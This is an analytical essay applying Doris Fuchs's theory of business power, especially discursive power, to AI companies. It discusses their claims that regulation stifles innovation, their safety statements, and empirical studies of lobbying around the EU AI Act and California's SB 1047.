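# Doris Fuchs's Discursive Power of Business, Applied to AI Companies

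## Fuchs's theory of how business gains power through ideas

Discursive power is the influence an actor gains by shaping ideas, norms, definitions of problems and opinions about who deserves a hearing in politics. In the mid-2000s, the political scientist Doris Fuchs identified it as one of three kinds of business power, and other scholars have since applied her scheme to large technology firms. AI companies are an obvious case. Their executives argue in public that regulation would hold back innovation and that their companies take the dangers of the technology seriously. Both arguments can affect how people see a political question before anyone votes on it.

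In *Business Power in Global Governance*, Fuchs (2007) asks whether large companies, especially transnational corporations, gained political power as the world economy globalized, and what limits that power. "Global governance" usually means rule-making across borders by governments, international organizations, companies and civil-society groups. Fuchs complains that much of the writing on it treated it as joint problem-solving and did not ask "who rules, how, and in whose interest." Popular authors did ask, but they tended to answer by comparing the size of corporations with the size of small national economies. In *The Power of Business*, the introduction to a journal issue organized around the same three kinds of power, Fuchs and Lederer (2007) object that such figures leave out the political process by which size turns into influence. The three kinds of power are meant to include that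 process in the analysis.

### Three kinds of power

Each kind comes from an older argument among political theorists. Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B when A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Fuchs calls the business version instrumental power, which is direct influence on decision-makers, mainly through lobbying and political donations.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that this misses the issues that never come up for decision because the people who might raise them know they would lose. Structural power, as Fuchs uses the term, comes from a firm's economic position and keeps issues from coming up in this way. A government that depends on companies for jobs and investment will drop some proposals without being asked. Fuchs and Lederer quote the British example that London's financial institutions might influence a Labour government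 more through their ability to send billions of pounds abroad in seconds than through anything their lobbyists said. Fuchs added an active form, rule-setting power, to this passive one. When an industry regulates itself, alone or in partnership with the state, firms help choose which matters get rules, then write and enforce those rules.

Steven Lukes added a third "face" of power in 1974. He wrote that A can also exercise power over B by "influencing, shaping, or determining his very wants." When businesses do this, Fuchs calls it discursive power.

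Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to make AI developers test their models before release. One developer's lobbyists meet committee members, which is instrumental power. Its managers hint that they may withdraw the product from the jurisdiction, which is structural power, though this power can also work without a hint if legislators already fear losing the product. Its chief executive tells newspapers that the bill will stifle progress, which is discursive power. If the company then joins its competitors in publishing a voluntary testing code, and the legislature decides the code is sufficient, the industry has also exercised rule-setting power.

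In real cases, Fuchs's categories overlap more, because they describe ways influence works, and a single speech can work in more than one way. The lobbyists will probably talk about progress too, and a public warning about progress can also serve as a reminder that the company might leave.

### How discursive power works

Fuchs and Lederer argue that discursive power creates interests as well as pursuing them, so it comes before anyone voices a demand. Most accounts of lobbying start later, with people who already know what they want, and ask who gets it. Discursive power also differs from the power to keep issues off the agenda, which leads citizens who want a testing rule to give up on it because they expect to lose. When discursive power works, it does not occur to citizens that untested release is disputed, or they see the risk as a normal part of progress. Business exercises this power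 through names, symbols, storylines and framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that one interpretation or remedy seems natural. Framing works best when it ties a new issue to a norm the audience already holds, such as the widely shared belief that progress is good.

Discursive power depends on political authority, the perception that an actor deserves a hearing and some trust on public questions. Politicians get this authority from elections and office. Companies, according to Fuchs and Lederer, get it from public trust in their ability to produce results, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls "output legitimacy," and from public trust in their intentions. The two familiar arguments of AI companies fit these sources rather well. An executive who warns that a law will stop progress is appealing to the company's ability to deliver it, while one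 who describes the company's safety work is asking for trust in its motives.

Theorists disagree about how far a company can steer the ideas and norms around it. For Michel Foucault, power runs through every social interaction and exists prior to interests and knowledge. No actor owns it, so it makes little sense to ask how much discursive power a particular company has. Lukes, by contrast, treats power as something actors exercise. Fuchs takes a middle position, which sociologists call structuration. Actors shape the norms around them, and those norms shape the actors and limit what they can do. Firms pursue their own advantage, but they also follow a "logic of appropriateness," a sense of how an actor of their kind should behave. Persuasive language can therefore bind the people who use it, because managers who have spent years presenting their company as responsible have also given its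 critics a standard to hold it to.

Fuchs and Lederer's examples of discursive power include statements on climate change by the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed mandatory cuts in emissions, and statements on corporate tax by individual chief executives. Other examples are efforts to portray corporations as good "corporate citizens," or politicians and campaigning groups as unreliable and incompetent. Companies pay for image campaigns, philanthropy and sponsored entertainment partly to build the authority that makes people take such statements seriously. Fuchs and Lederer's broadest example is the promotion of consumer culture, which directs public attention and desire without mentioning policy. If discursive power includes soft drink advertising, it is hard to say which corporate communication it excludes.

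Fuchs gives special weight to privatization as a signal that business has acquired political authority, because people once thought infrastructure, health care and education too sensitive to leave to the market. The signal is indirect. A finance ministry may sell a water company because it needs the money or because investors expect the sale, and neither motive involves a belief that companies have a rightful place in politics.

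One kind of power can substitute for another. A firm that cannot credibly threaten to leave may lobby harder, and a firm whose ideas have already spread has less need to do either. The kinds of power can also combine. In the same journal issue, Andreas Nölke and James Perry studied international accounting standards, which a private body writes. The growing acceptance of "fair value" accounting reflected the discursive power of capital. The standard-setter's structural position kept the matter out of ordinary politics, where opponents could have organized. Lobby groups in Germany used instrumental power to resist the standards in parts of the economy. Businesses were on more than one side of that fight, which shows the risk of treating "business" as a single speaker.

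Substitution also makes discursive power harder to measure. If successful ideas reduce the need for lobbying, a business with a small lobbying budget may have great discursive power or none.

### What kind of evidence the book offers

Fuchs's book reviews existing research on the political activities of business since the 1970s and sorts it into the three kinds of power, rather than testing a hypothesis. Its conclusions therefore depend on the quality of those studies. The book looks for trends common to different countries and industries, applies mainly to large firms in industrialized countries, and leaves out corruption and influence through the courts.

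Fuchs found that businesses lobby more than they did, and at more levels of government, but she found it hard to say whether their influence had grown to match. The evidence on agenda-setting power was ambiguous, while rule-setting power had clearly increased. She also found a noticeable rise in the *efforts* of business to exercise discursive power, and a position for business that was "privileged but contested." More effort does not establish that anybody changed their mind, and Fuchs and Lederer call discursive power the least explored of the three kinds and the evidence on it "sketchy." Some later work has addressed this gap. In *Shaping Sustainability*, Kolleck (2012) found that multinational companies take part in the debate on sustainable development to legitimize the ideas of the business community, but this finding also concerns what companies are trying to do, not whether they succeed.

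Fuchs is skeptical of scholars who deny that business has much influence, but she also rejects the picture of corporations ruling the world. She writes that civil society may well have the decisive voice in visible, short-term political fights. Two years earlier, in *Commanding heights?*, Fuchs (2005) had argued that the heights business had supposedly reached stood on "shaky ground." A later Dutch case fits this caution. In *How does business power operate?*, Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022) traced the government's plan to abolish a dividend tax, a change that would have benefited several large multinationals. The plan collapsed in 2018 before it took effect.

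### Objections to the theory

Power that stops people from noticing a conflict leaves little evidence. Fuchs and Lederer admit that structural power may not "leave a trace," since nobody needs to voice the threat to move investment. They say this only of structural power, but discursive power is even harder to detect. If hardly anyone in a country wants testing rules for AI, companies may have talked the public out of wanting them. People may just as well have considered the rules and rejected them, or never have thought about AI at all. The public is silent in each case, so researchers can't distinguish these cases if they treat silence as a sign of power. They need to compare the same people before and after they hear the companies' message, or people who heard it with people who didn't.

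Clara Heinrich's *Beyond formal politics* (2024) partly addresses this problem. Heinrich credits Fuchs with bringing the third face of power into the study of business, but finds Fuchs's concept too focused on discourse to be much use to scholars who study institutions, people and money. Heinrich proposes replacing it with "epistemic business power," which covers firms' use of public relations to shape beliefs about which problems, goals and methods politics should consider. The case study is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in the United States and Germany. Neither of the older kinds of power explains BlackRock's position well, because it invests largely by tracking indexes and so cannot easily threaten to sell, and its recorded lobbying is modest beside that of earlier financial giants. Heinrich analyzed what the company communicated and how the media received it, and added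 expert interviews and ownership data. Studying the media's reception improves on reading corporate texts alone because it looks for effects on the audience. This analysis indicated that BlackRock's economic prominence won it attention and made others more inclined to treat it as a legitimate authority, which suggests that much of this power came from BlackRock's size and not from its arguments.

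Heinrich's boundaries would also reclassify part of the AI example. When a firm appeals to the public to affect a bill already under negotiation, political scientists commonly call this "outside lobbying" and count it as instrumental power. The chief executive's warning about progress would then fall outside the third face of power, which for Heinrich concerns more general beliefs formed before any particular policy is under discussion. Babic and colleagues report that Tasha Fairfield counts all discursive power as instrumental, because it consists mostly of media access, technical expertise and informal ties to policymakers. They reply that changing dominant ideas often has more to do with the public than with policymakers directly. They read Fuchs and Lederer as treating discursive power as the ideational half of structural power. The same speech can therefore be classed as instrumental,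 structural or discursive, depending on the author. It is least confusing to keep Fuchs's label for public argument, whether or not a bill is pending, and to say each time whether the evidence concerns the argument, its reception or its effect. Effect also differs from regulatory capture, meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, because an audience can believe a company whose side then loses the vote.

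Hans-Jürgen Bieling raised a different objection in *The Other Side of the Coin* (2007), the closing article of the journal issue that Fuchs and Lederer introduced. He argues that transnational business has not generally weakened the state but has advanced a "business-oriented transformation of statehood." If he is right, a framework that treats companies and governments as separate sides and measures the influence between them will miss how far each depends on the other. The objection matters whenever a researcher finds officials using the language of industry, because shared vocabulary is evidence of shared assumptions but doesn't show who persuaded whom. A minister who wants a national AI industry for military or economic reasons may speak of innovation exactly as an executive does without having learned to do so from one.

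Fuchs makes discursive power depend on authority but does not explain why anyone would grant authority on public questions to an organization that exists to make a profit. Calmettes and Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, address this question using concepts from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. They argue that the usual explanations (new technology, the special resources of firms, the spread of free-market policy) account for business's power but not its authority. Resources become authority only when other actors recognize them as legitimate competence. Bourdieu called resources recognized in this way "symbolic capital." Large technology companies are an example. They spend heavily on research, which attracts skilled engineers and brings prestige, and they can use that prestige to justify a role in making rules.

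Their main case is the World Economic Forum, the business-funded organization that meets each year at Davos. In 1999 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, chose Davos to announce the Global Compact, a UN initiative to give companies a greater role in governance, which now has more than 24,000 participants. States and international organizations later used the Forum's phrase "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" in their policy documents. Authority is a vague notion, but acts of recognition like these can be observed. A researcher could look for them in AI policy by checking who invites a company to advise, who cites its reports, and who adopts its terms. However, they trace this recognition only for the Forum and use the technology companies as illustrations.

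### Applying the scheme to technology firms

The legal scholars Phoa and Gerbrandy (2024) use Fuchs's taxonomy explicitly in *Regulating the Discursive Power of Big Tech Companies*. They define the discursive power of large technology companies as the part of their power that shapes "societal and political discourses, ideas and norms." Their first example is the companies' combined lobbying expenditure of 113 million euros in 2023, which they take to indicate a power to shape political and academic agendas and the content of laws such as the EU's AI Act. Fuchs would have classed that spending as instrumental power. Phoa and Gerbrandy's choice has some justification, since they also have in mind the funding of think tanks and academic research, and such money buys arguments as well as access. But a spending total doesn't show how much went to arguments and how much to access, or whether the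 arguments convinced anyone.

Phoa and Gerbrandy's remaining examples concern how platforms shape debate. Recommendation algorithms determine which posts and search results people see. Through content moderation, companies decide what users may say and sometimes who may speak, as when Twitter banned Donald Trump. Even a limit of 280 characters affects the quality of debate. Phoa and Gerbrandy accept that lobbying and research funding are corporate discursive power "of old", but a company can now amplify its own campaign through channels it owns and aim it at individuals using data it has collected. *Unveiling the Discursive Power of Big Tech* (Gerbrandy, Morozovaite and Phoa, 2025) examines whether EU competition law can protect the digital public sphere. It proposes three routes: stretching the harms the law already recognizes, finding harms that damage both competition and the plurality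 of debate, or creating a new category of harm to democracy.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, also take the three labels from Fuchs, citing a 2013 handbook chapter of hers alongside Lukes. They apply the labels to what governments and companies can do *with* AI systems. For a government, autonomous weapons add instrumental power, mass surveillance adds structural power, and propaganda tailored to the individual adds discursive power. For a company, AI can mean closer control of employees, a concentration of computing resources, and a public that comes to accept AI in every product as normal. They draw the boundaries differently again, classing public relations aimed at consumers as instrumental, and they concede that corporate influence on identity and preferences is hard to capture. Their account also illustrates Bieling's point, because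 they describe the American and Chinese governments as already treating AI as central to national competitiveness, so neither has much need for a company to frame the issue for it.

Researchers in this literature use "discursive power" to mean two different things. One is power over public debate through products. A company whose chatbot or search engine millions of people consult can affect what they read about a bill even if its executives never mention it. Studying this kind of power requires examining rankings, moderation decisions and the systems' outputs. The other is power over policy through argument, which is what Fuchs and Lederer had in mind when they cited the Global Climate Coalition. The two can occur together, as when a platform promotes its owner's campaign, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The claims that regulation harms innovation and that AI companies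 can be trusted with safety are arguments, so they fall under the second meaning. They appear in speeches, consultation responses and published policies, which researchers can collect and compare with what legislators and the public later say.

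## Studies of the claim that regulation harms innovation

The innovation framing presents regulation as harmful to innovation, competitiveness or national strength. It is much older than AI. After the United States tightened its testing of new medicines in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws a parallel between that complaint and the framing's use in AI policy. The framing has several versions in AI policy, and one document often contains most of them.

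The simplest version of the claim is that rules stifle progress. President Trump warned against such rules for AI in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The "red tape" version is that rules are too numerous and complex. In a March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas, OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI-related bills in the American states and warned that this "patchwork of regulations risks bogging down innovation." OpenAI also made the competitiveness argument, that state laws could "hinder our economic competitiveness," and the race argument, that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Google told the same officials that the country was in "a global AI competition" and that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks." The last version is that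 AI needs rules, but governments should wait until the technology has matured.

Companies can claim that regulation harms innovation without opposing all regulation. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) rejects the "false dichotomy between innovation-halting regulation and the Wild West." It also argues that the most advanced AI is moving "too fast for traditional bureaucracy" and that the greatest risk would be missing the benefits. It proposes a new regulator, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, with company representatives on its board. In Fuchs's terms, this is a discursive argument for giving companies rule-setting power.

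Politicians use the same language. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar," warned that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months over China through overregulation, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September, American officials and AI executives argued together against regulating AI, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

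The officials may not have learned this from the companies. OpenAI's submission opens with a sentence from one of Trump's executive orders and later quotes a speech by Vice President Vance. In this case the company was repeating the government's words, and Bieling raised this difficulty with treating shared vocabulary as evidence of corporate influence. The companies also do not always take this side. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development of the most advanced AI in December 2026, and that Chinese experts answered that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

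### Counting the claim in news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to count these arguments. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, the team listed 27 "mechanisms" by which companies gain influence over their regulators. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

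The team does not use Fuchs's framework, but its list covers all three of her kinds of power. The category for knowledge and debate, which contains ten of the 27 mechanisms, is closest to discursive power.

Birhane and colleagues then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports, sampled from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw, and noted any narrative used to justify them. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found justifying narratives in 49 articles.

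The most common narrative was "regulation stifles innovation," which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, just ahead of "red tape" (15) and competitiveness (12). It appeared in 6 of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected (24 percent) and about 10 of the 75 from Reuters (13 percent). The researchers had deliberately built their collection from articles about regulation and capture, so the 24 percent is not a measure of how common the claim is in the press. This selection can make a large difference, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' articles and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Thirteen percent is therefore the better estimate, but it applies only to Reuters reports on AI regulation at certain busy moments.

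The coding involved considerable judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common in 44, and none in common in 35. They then talked through each disagreement and dropped any mechanism on which they could not agree. This removes simple oversights, but it doesn't show that another team would arrive at the same 249. The paper gives no agreement figure for the narratives, which the readers recorded as free text and the team later grouped by theme.

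Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not establish causes or regulatory outcomes. Their own summary of the study goes further, calling the industry's control of narrative and regulation a "significant threat to rule of law." A count of press reports can't support that claim, because it shows what journalists reported people as doing and saying, whereas regulatory capture in the usual sense is a policy outcome. The label "government adopting industry framing," which most often accompanied the competitiveness narrative, also assumes that the framing began with industry, and a news article will seldom establish that.

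A harder problem is that the scheme can count a company's accurate statements as influence. One mechanism, "undermining risks," covers companies that disregard, diminish or hide the harms of AI. Another, "ethics washing," covers companies that pose as guardians of ethics or safety without meaningful action. A company can therefore count as exerting influence both when it plays down danger and when it stresses how careful it is. The definitions exempt safety claims backed by real action, so a developer that promised a test and then published the results should not count. There is no similar exception for a company that calls a risk small when it is small, or that complains about a rule that really is unfair, which the scheme labels "playing victim." To separate these cases, a reader would need to know the size of the risk or the merits of the rule, and news reports rarely contain enough to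 judge either. The scheme can give a negative result, since the readers found no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles, but that result applies to whole articles, and individual company statements need a separate test.

### What business told the EU

Press reports favor conflict, so it helps to look at what companies said when the European Commission asked all sides the same questions in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyzes 505 of the responses, about 40 percent of them from companies and business associations. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were about various dangers of AI and how important they considered various mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

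Businesses were less concerned than any other group, with an estimated concern score of 3.92, compared with 4.60 for non-governmental organizations and 4.39 for academic institutions. They also wanted less demanding rules, scoring 4.18 against 4.72 and 4.54, though 4.18 is still above the scale's point for "important." Technology companies' support for mandatory requirements did not differ significantly from that of other businesses. The gap between businesses and all other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

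The innovation framing appeared in the written comments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, warned that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation." In 2020, business as a whole accepted binding rules in principle but used the innovation framing against particular ones. These responses predate ChatGPT by more than two years, and companies may tell a regulator something more agreeable than they tell their lobbyists. The study also takes preferences as given, so it cannot show how people came to see innovation and protection as rivals. Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship may be more complicated than a trade-off, but say that what matters for their purposes is that the participants perceive one.

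In *Innovation or irrelevance*, SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches and campaigns on corporate power, describes how large technology firms promoted that perception. The article is part of a series that ends with proposed counter-strategies. SOMO argues that the companies told the same story about each new EU law, including the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, claiming that innovation brings growth while regulation brings stagnation and irrelevance. A leaked Google memo described a plan to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academics and think tanks. Before the proposals for the first two laws were public, a Google-funded report estimated that they would eliminate 2 million jobs and reduce output by 85 billion euros. Later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with technology-industry funding, estimated that the AI Act would cost 31 billion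 euros over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent.

The number of speakers matters as much as the message. A legislator who hears the same warning from a company, an economic consultancy, a think tank and an association of small businesses may take it for a broad consensus, and may not know that one company helped to pay for all four. SOMO gives the example of the Connected Commerce Council, whose work in Europe Google had funded. The council sent voting recommendations to members of the European Parliament in the name of small firms, but when journalists contacted the firms, most did not remember signing.

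Several of the organizations replied. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for Data Innovation's parent think tank, called the suggestion that funding determined its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had also criticized large technology companies. SOMO answers that analysts may sincerely believe what they write, and that companies choose to fund the ones who already agree with them. This seems to explain correctly how money can amplify an argument without corrupting anyone, but it doesn't establish whether the argument is wrong.

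SOMO's claim that the campaign worked is less well supported. Its evidence is largely that certain events followed the lobbying, such as the Parliament's decision to drop a full ban on advertising that tracks users. The interviewees it names come from two other groups critical of corporate lobbying, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. All three laws also passed, though companies won concessions.

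### The race with China

The race framing presents regulation as a danger to the country, not only a cost to companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Abiri traces how officials and companies in the United States, and in a different way in China, use this framing to argue against oversight. Abiri calls the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice," which holds that a country should give up safety rules now to win the race and "tidy up later." When policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, opposing regulation comes to seem the only patriotic position, even though other positions are reasonable.

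Abiri argues that the doctrine depends on three assumptions: that a lead a country gains through speed will last, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri disputes the first by citing a public ranking of chatbots, on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those figures are old for this field, but Sacks's six to nine months is also a short lead. OpenAI used the same trend to argue for relief from state laws, telling the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing." A narrow lead can support either side, and the disagreement is about how much a few months matter. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive advantages, but replies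 that rivals would soon have the same capabilities, and everyone would then face cyberattacks, biological weapons and perhaps uncontrollable systems with fewer defenses. This is a forecast, and people who believe that an early lead compounds will not accept it.

The framing also tends to leave out Chinese regulation. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. The Eco-Business opinion piece *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* also describes an extensive Chinese framework. Abiri writes that Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, and some scholars think this was meant to help Chinese companies compete.

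In practice, the race argument is used against rules that bind American developers and for rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI asked for protection from state laws on the security of advanced models, and in the same document asked the federal government to keep export controls and coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. Trump warned about stifling the industry days after his government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

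### Whether the claim is true

The claim that regulation harms innovation may be correct, even if companies also use it as a tactic. The second assumption Abiri examines is that oversight slows developers. Abiri favors regulation and concludes that the assumption is wrong, but some of the evidence in the article supports it. The Chinese company Baidu held back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory assessment. After the Dodd-Frank Act reformed American banking in 2010, 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan.

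The evidence that regulation does not harm innovation comes mostly from industries other than AI, and it is less decisive than Abiri suggests. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. Participants reached the market in 40 percent less time than firms that went through standard authorization, and their funding rose by 15 percent. This shows that a well-designed procedure can be quick, but it also implies that the standard one was slow. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and work to deadlines. The complaint about delay had some basis, but the remedy was to give reviewers more resources, not to end safety testing. Abiri also cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules tended to encourage innovation. But a rule that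 rewards cleaner engines gives engineers something to invent, and it is not obvious that requiring safety tests for a chatbot would do the same.

For Europe, Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms, but attributes the gap between European and American technology companies far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets than to regulation. The evidence here that comes closest to being direct evidence about AI is from China, and it is mixed. Baidu waited half a year, but most leading models later cleared the regulatory process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized.

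The sensible conclusion is that some rules slow some developers, that small firms suffer most, and that the effect depends heavily on how the regulator is designed and staffed. This is a much weaker claim than "regulation stifles innovation," but it is a good reason not to dismiss a complaint about regulation merely because a company made it.

Companies can exercise discursive power even through a true complaint, by influencing which questions people ask. Suppose a testing law really would delay each new model by three months, and companies say so at every hearing and in every study they commission. Legislators may come to judge the bill by the length of the delay, and ask less often what the tests would catch or who would bear the harm if nobody ran them.

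One could object that this stretches "power" to cover any successful argument. Lukes reserved the word for influence that goes against the other party's interests, which would exclude persuading a public that gains from faster innovation. Fuchs's broader use avoids deciding what people's real interests are, but it also means that a finding of discursive power does not by itself show that anything is wrong. A more useful question is whether critics with equally good evidence would get an equal hearing. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Times coverage of AI in which 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Part of the difference arises because companies know more about their products, but a gap that large still makes true claims about delay much more likely to reach the public than equally true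 claims about harm.

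## What AI companies' safety statements show

Leaders of AI companies volunteer that their technology could escape human control, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying that smoking causes cancer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a lab insider who admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. These warnings seem to invite regulation, so a theory of how business gains power through ideas has to explain how they could help the companies.

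The safety framing presents AI as dangerous and its developers as responsible or expert guardians against the danger. A company can gain from looking like a guardian even if the talk of danger frightens people.

Companies that warn about AI's dangers can gain a reputation for expertise. If a technology is dangerous and hard to understand, legislators will want to hear from the people who build it. Fuchs and Lederer trace companies' political authority to public trust in their competence and intentions. A company that issues a warning can gain both kinds of trust, because it appears to understand the danger and to be honest enough to admit it. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, points out that the American government's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It concludes that companies had persuaded the government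 to let industry expertise lead. But the government may have signed simply because it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Developers' control over access is closer to structural power than to persuasion.

When companies warn about AI, they also select which risks count. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI called for special oversight of superintelligence but cautioned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar," as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Every product then on sale, including OpenAI's, was below that bar. AI Now argues that concern about human extinction often drew attention away from harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination by automated systems. Those harms still received some attention, as Vice President Kamala Harris made the same complaint in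 a speech during Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023.

Finally, safety work can make voluntary measures look sufficient. In Fuchs's scheme, a company uses rule-setting power when it runs those measures and discursive power when it persuades others that they are enough. It can do one without the other, for instance by publishing a testing policy and also asking for a law. It can also persuade without the "ethics washing" that Birhane and colleagues counted, because a real safety program probably reassures legislators better than an empty one.

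### How safety tools can affect the law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine this third possibility most closely. They start from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to escape copyright law, and do not use Fuchs's framework. They distinguish between technologies that help companies avoid existing law and those that help them steer future law.

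Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to use an encryption technique that let them match online advertisements to purchases in shops without exchanging their raw records. Google said the encryption hid personally identifiable information from both sides. Since many privacy laws apply only to identifiable information, a company can argue that such a system falls outside them, even though the company learns more about how consumers behave.

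Steering future law is closer to discursive power. Yew and Judge discuss three practices that companies present as good for safety or innovation:

- **Open models.** Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act because of its importance to innovation. The final law contains an exemption, though not for high-risk systems or prohibited uses. Companies also benefit from the vagueness of the word "open," which Meta applied to models that critics said did not qualify.
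- **Evaluations.** These are tests of what a model can do. Companies build them into "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reaches a certain level of capability triggers certain safeguards. Yew and Judge argue that companies call the tests rigorous when defending these commitments, but call the science "nascent" when governments consider binding rules.
- **Alignment techniques.** Some developers use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Yew and Judge argue that describing this as automatic hides the human labor involved and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

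The point about evaluations is the strongest. Tests can be reliable for some dangers and immature for others, so a company may honestly believe that they are good enough to guide its releases but not to base a law on. However, if the tests are too immature for a legislature to rely on, they are also a weak basis for a company's own decision to release a model. A company that accepts the uncertainty when releasing a model but not when legislation is proposed needs to explain why.

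Yew and Judge are less convincing on whether these arguments worked. Google requested an open-source exemption and the EU granted one, but universities and volunteer programmers had their own reasons to want it. Their evidence on alignment includes a case in which an official body treated a company's description as fact. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that "Constitutional AI," Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model follows them. The archive unit does not write AI law, however.

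Yew and Judge also say that these tools are not necessarily ineffective and that some may give people significant protection. Encryption, for example, can keep messages private and also spare a company the cost of answering subpoenas. A legislator therefore needs to ask separately whether a tool protects anyone and whether it weakens a law.

### Agreement until the law became binding

The EU had an earlier version of this debate, about "ethical AI." Evers's *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024) compares what Google, Microsoft and the European Commission wrote on the subject between 2017 and June 2023. Evers examines whether the three used the same words and meant the same things by them. Evers uses the Marxist theorist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, a way of speaking so dominant that it passes for common sense, rather than Fuchs's framework.

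From 2018 until about 2020, when the Commission announced that it intended to legislate, Google, Microsoft and the Commission endorsed similar principles, such as fairness and accountability. They also treated unfairness mainly as a technical fault that engineers could fix. The Commission regarded voluntary principles as a step toward law, whereas Google and Microsoft regarded them as enough. This difference was easy to overlook because the companies stayed vague.

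The disagreement became public with the 2021 AI Act proposal, which gave authorities access to training data and, in some cases, source code. Both companies objected, citing privacy, security and trade secrets. The proposal also required datasets to be "free of errors and complete," which Google called technically infeasible. Both companies preferred rules that set a target and left the method to them.

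Some of these objections were reasonable. Nobody can guarantee an error-free dataset, and the final law requires one only "to the best extent possible." Evers also found that the Commission may have influenced the companies, which endorsed regulation in proportion to risk only after the Commission had proposed it. Bieling warned about this kind of mutual dependence.

The study covers two companies, and a single researcher chose and interpreted the passages. Evers does not claim that the proposal caused the change. The comparison is still a useful method, because a company's opinion on a particular clause reveals much more than a general statement in favor of responsible AI, which commits the company to nothing.

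### California's SB 1047

American companies faced a similar choice in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to document their safety measures and submit to review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that regulation was "essential," but fifteen months later the company opposed the bill. It warned that the bill might slow progress and argued that the federal government should regulate such models.

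Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, and the legislature made many of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, 2024 that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added, "we are not certain of this." Yew and Judge note that, in correspondence on the bill, Amodei also used the immaturity of safety testing as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, opposed the bill and asked throughout for exceptions for open-source models.

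Commercial interest explains some of this. Meta released its models openly, so it would have benefited from an open-source exception. But commercial interest does not easily explain why OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic gave it lukewarm support. The two companies sold similar products, had both published voluntary safety policies, and would have had similar duties under the bill.

AI Now Institute researchers treat the episode as proof that the industry's support for regulation was superficial. In their account, companies praised guardrails in 2023 and abandoned them when political power moved toward deregulation. They say Anthropic "waffled" and politicians "fell in line" when eight Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom, who vetoed the bill, about California's "innovation economy."

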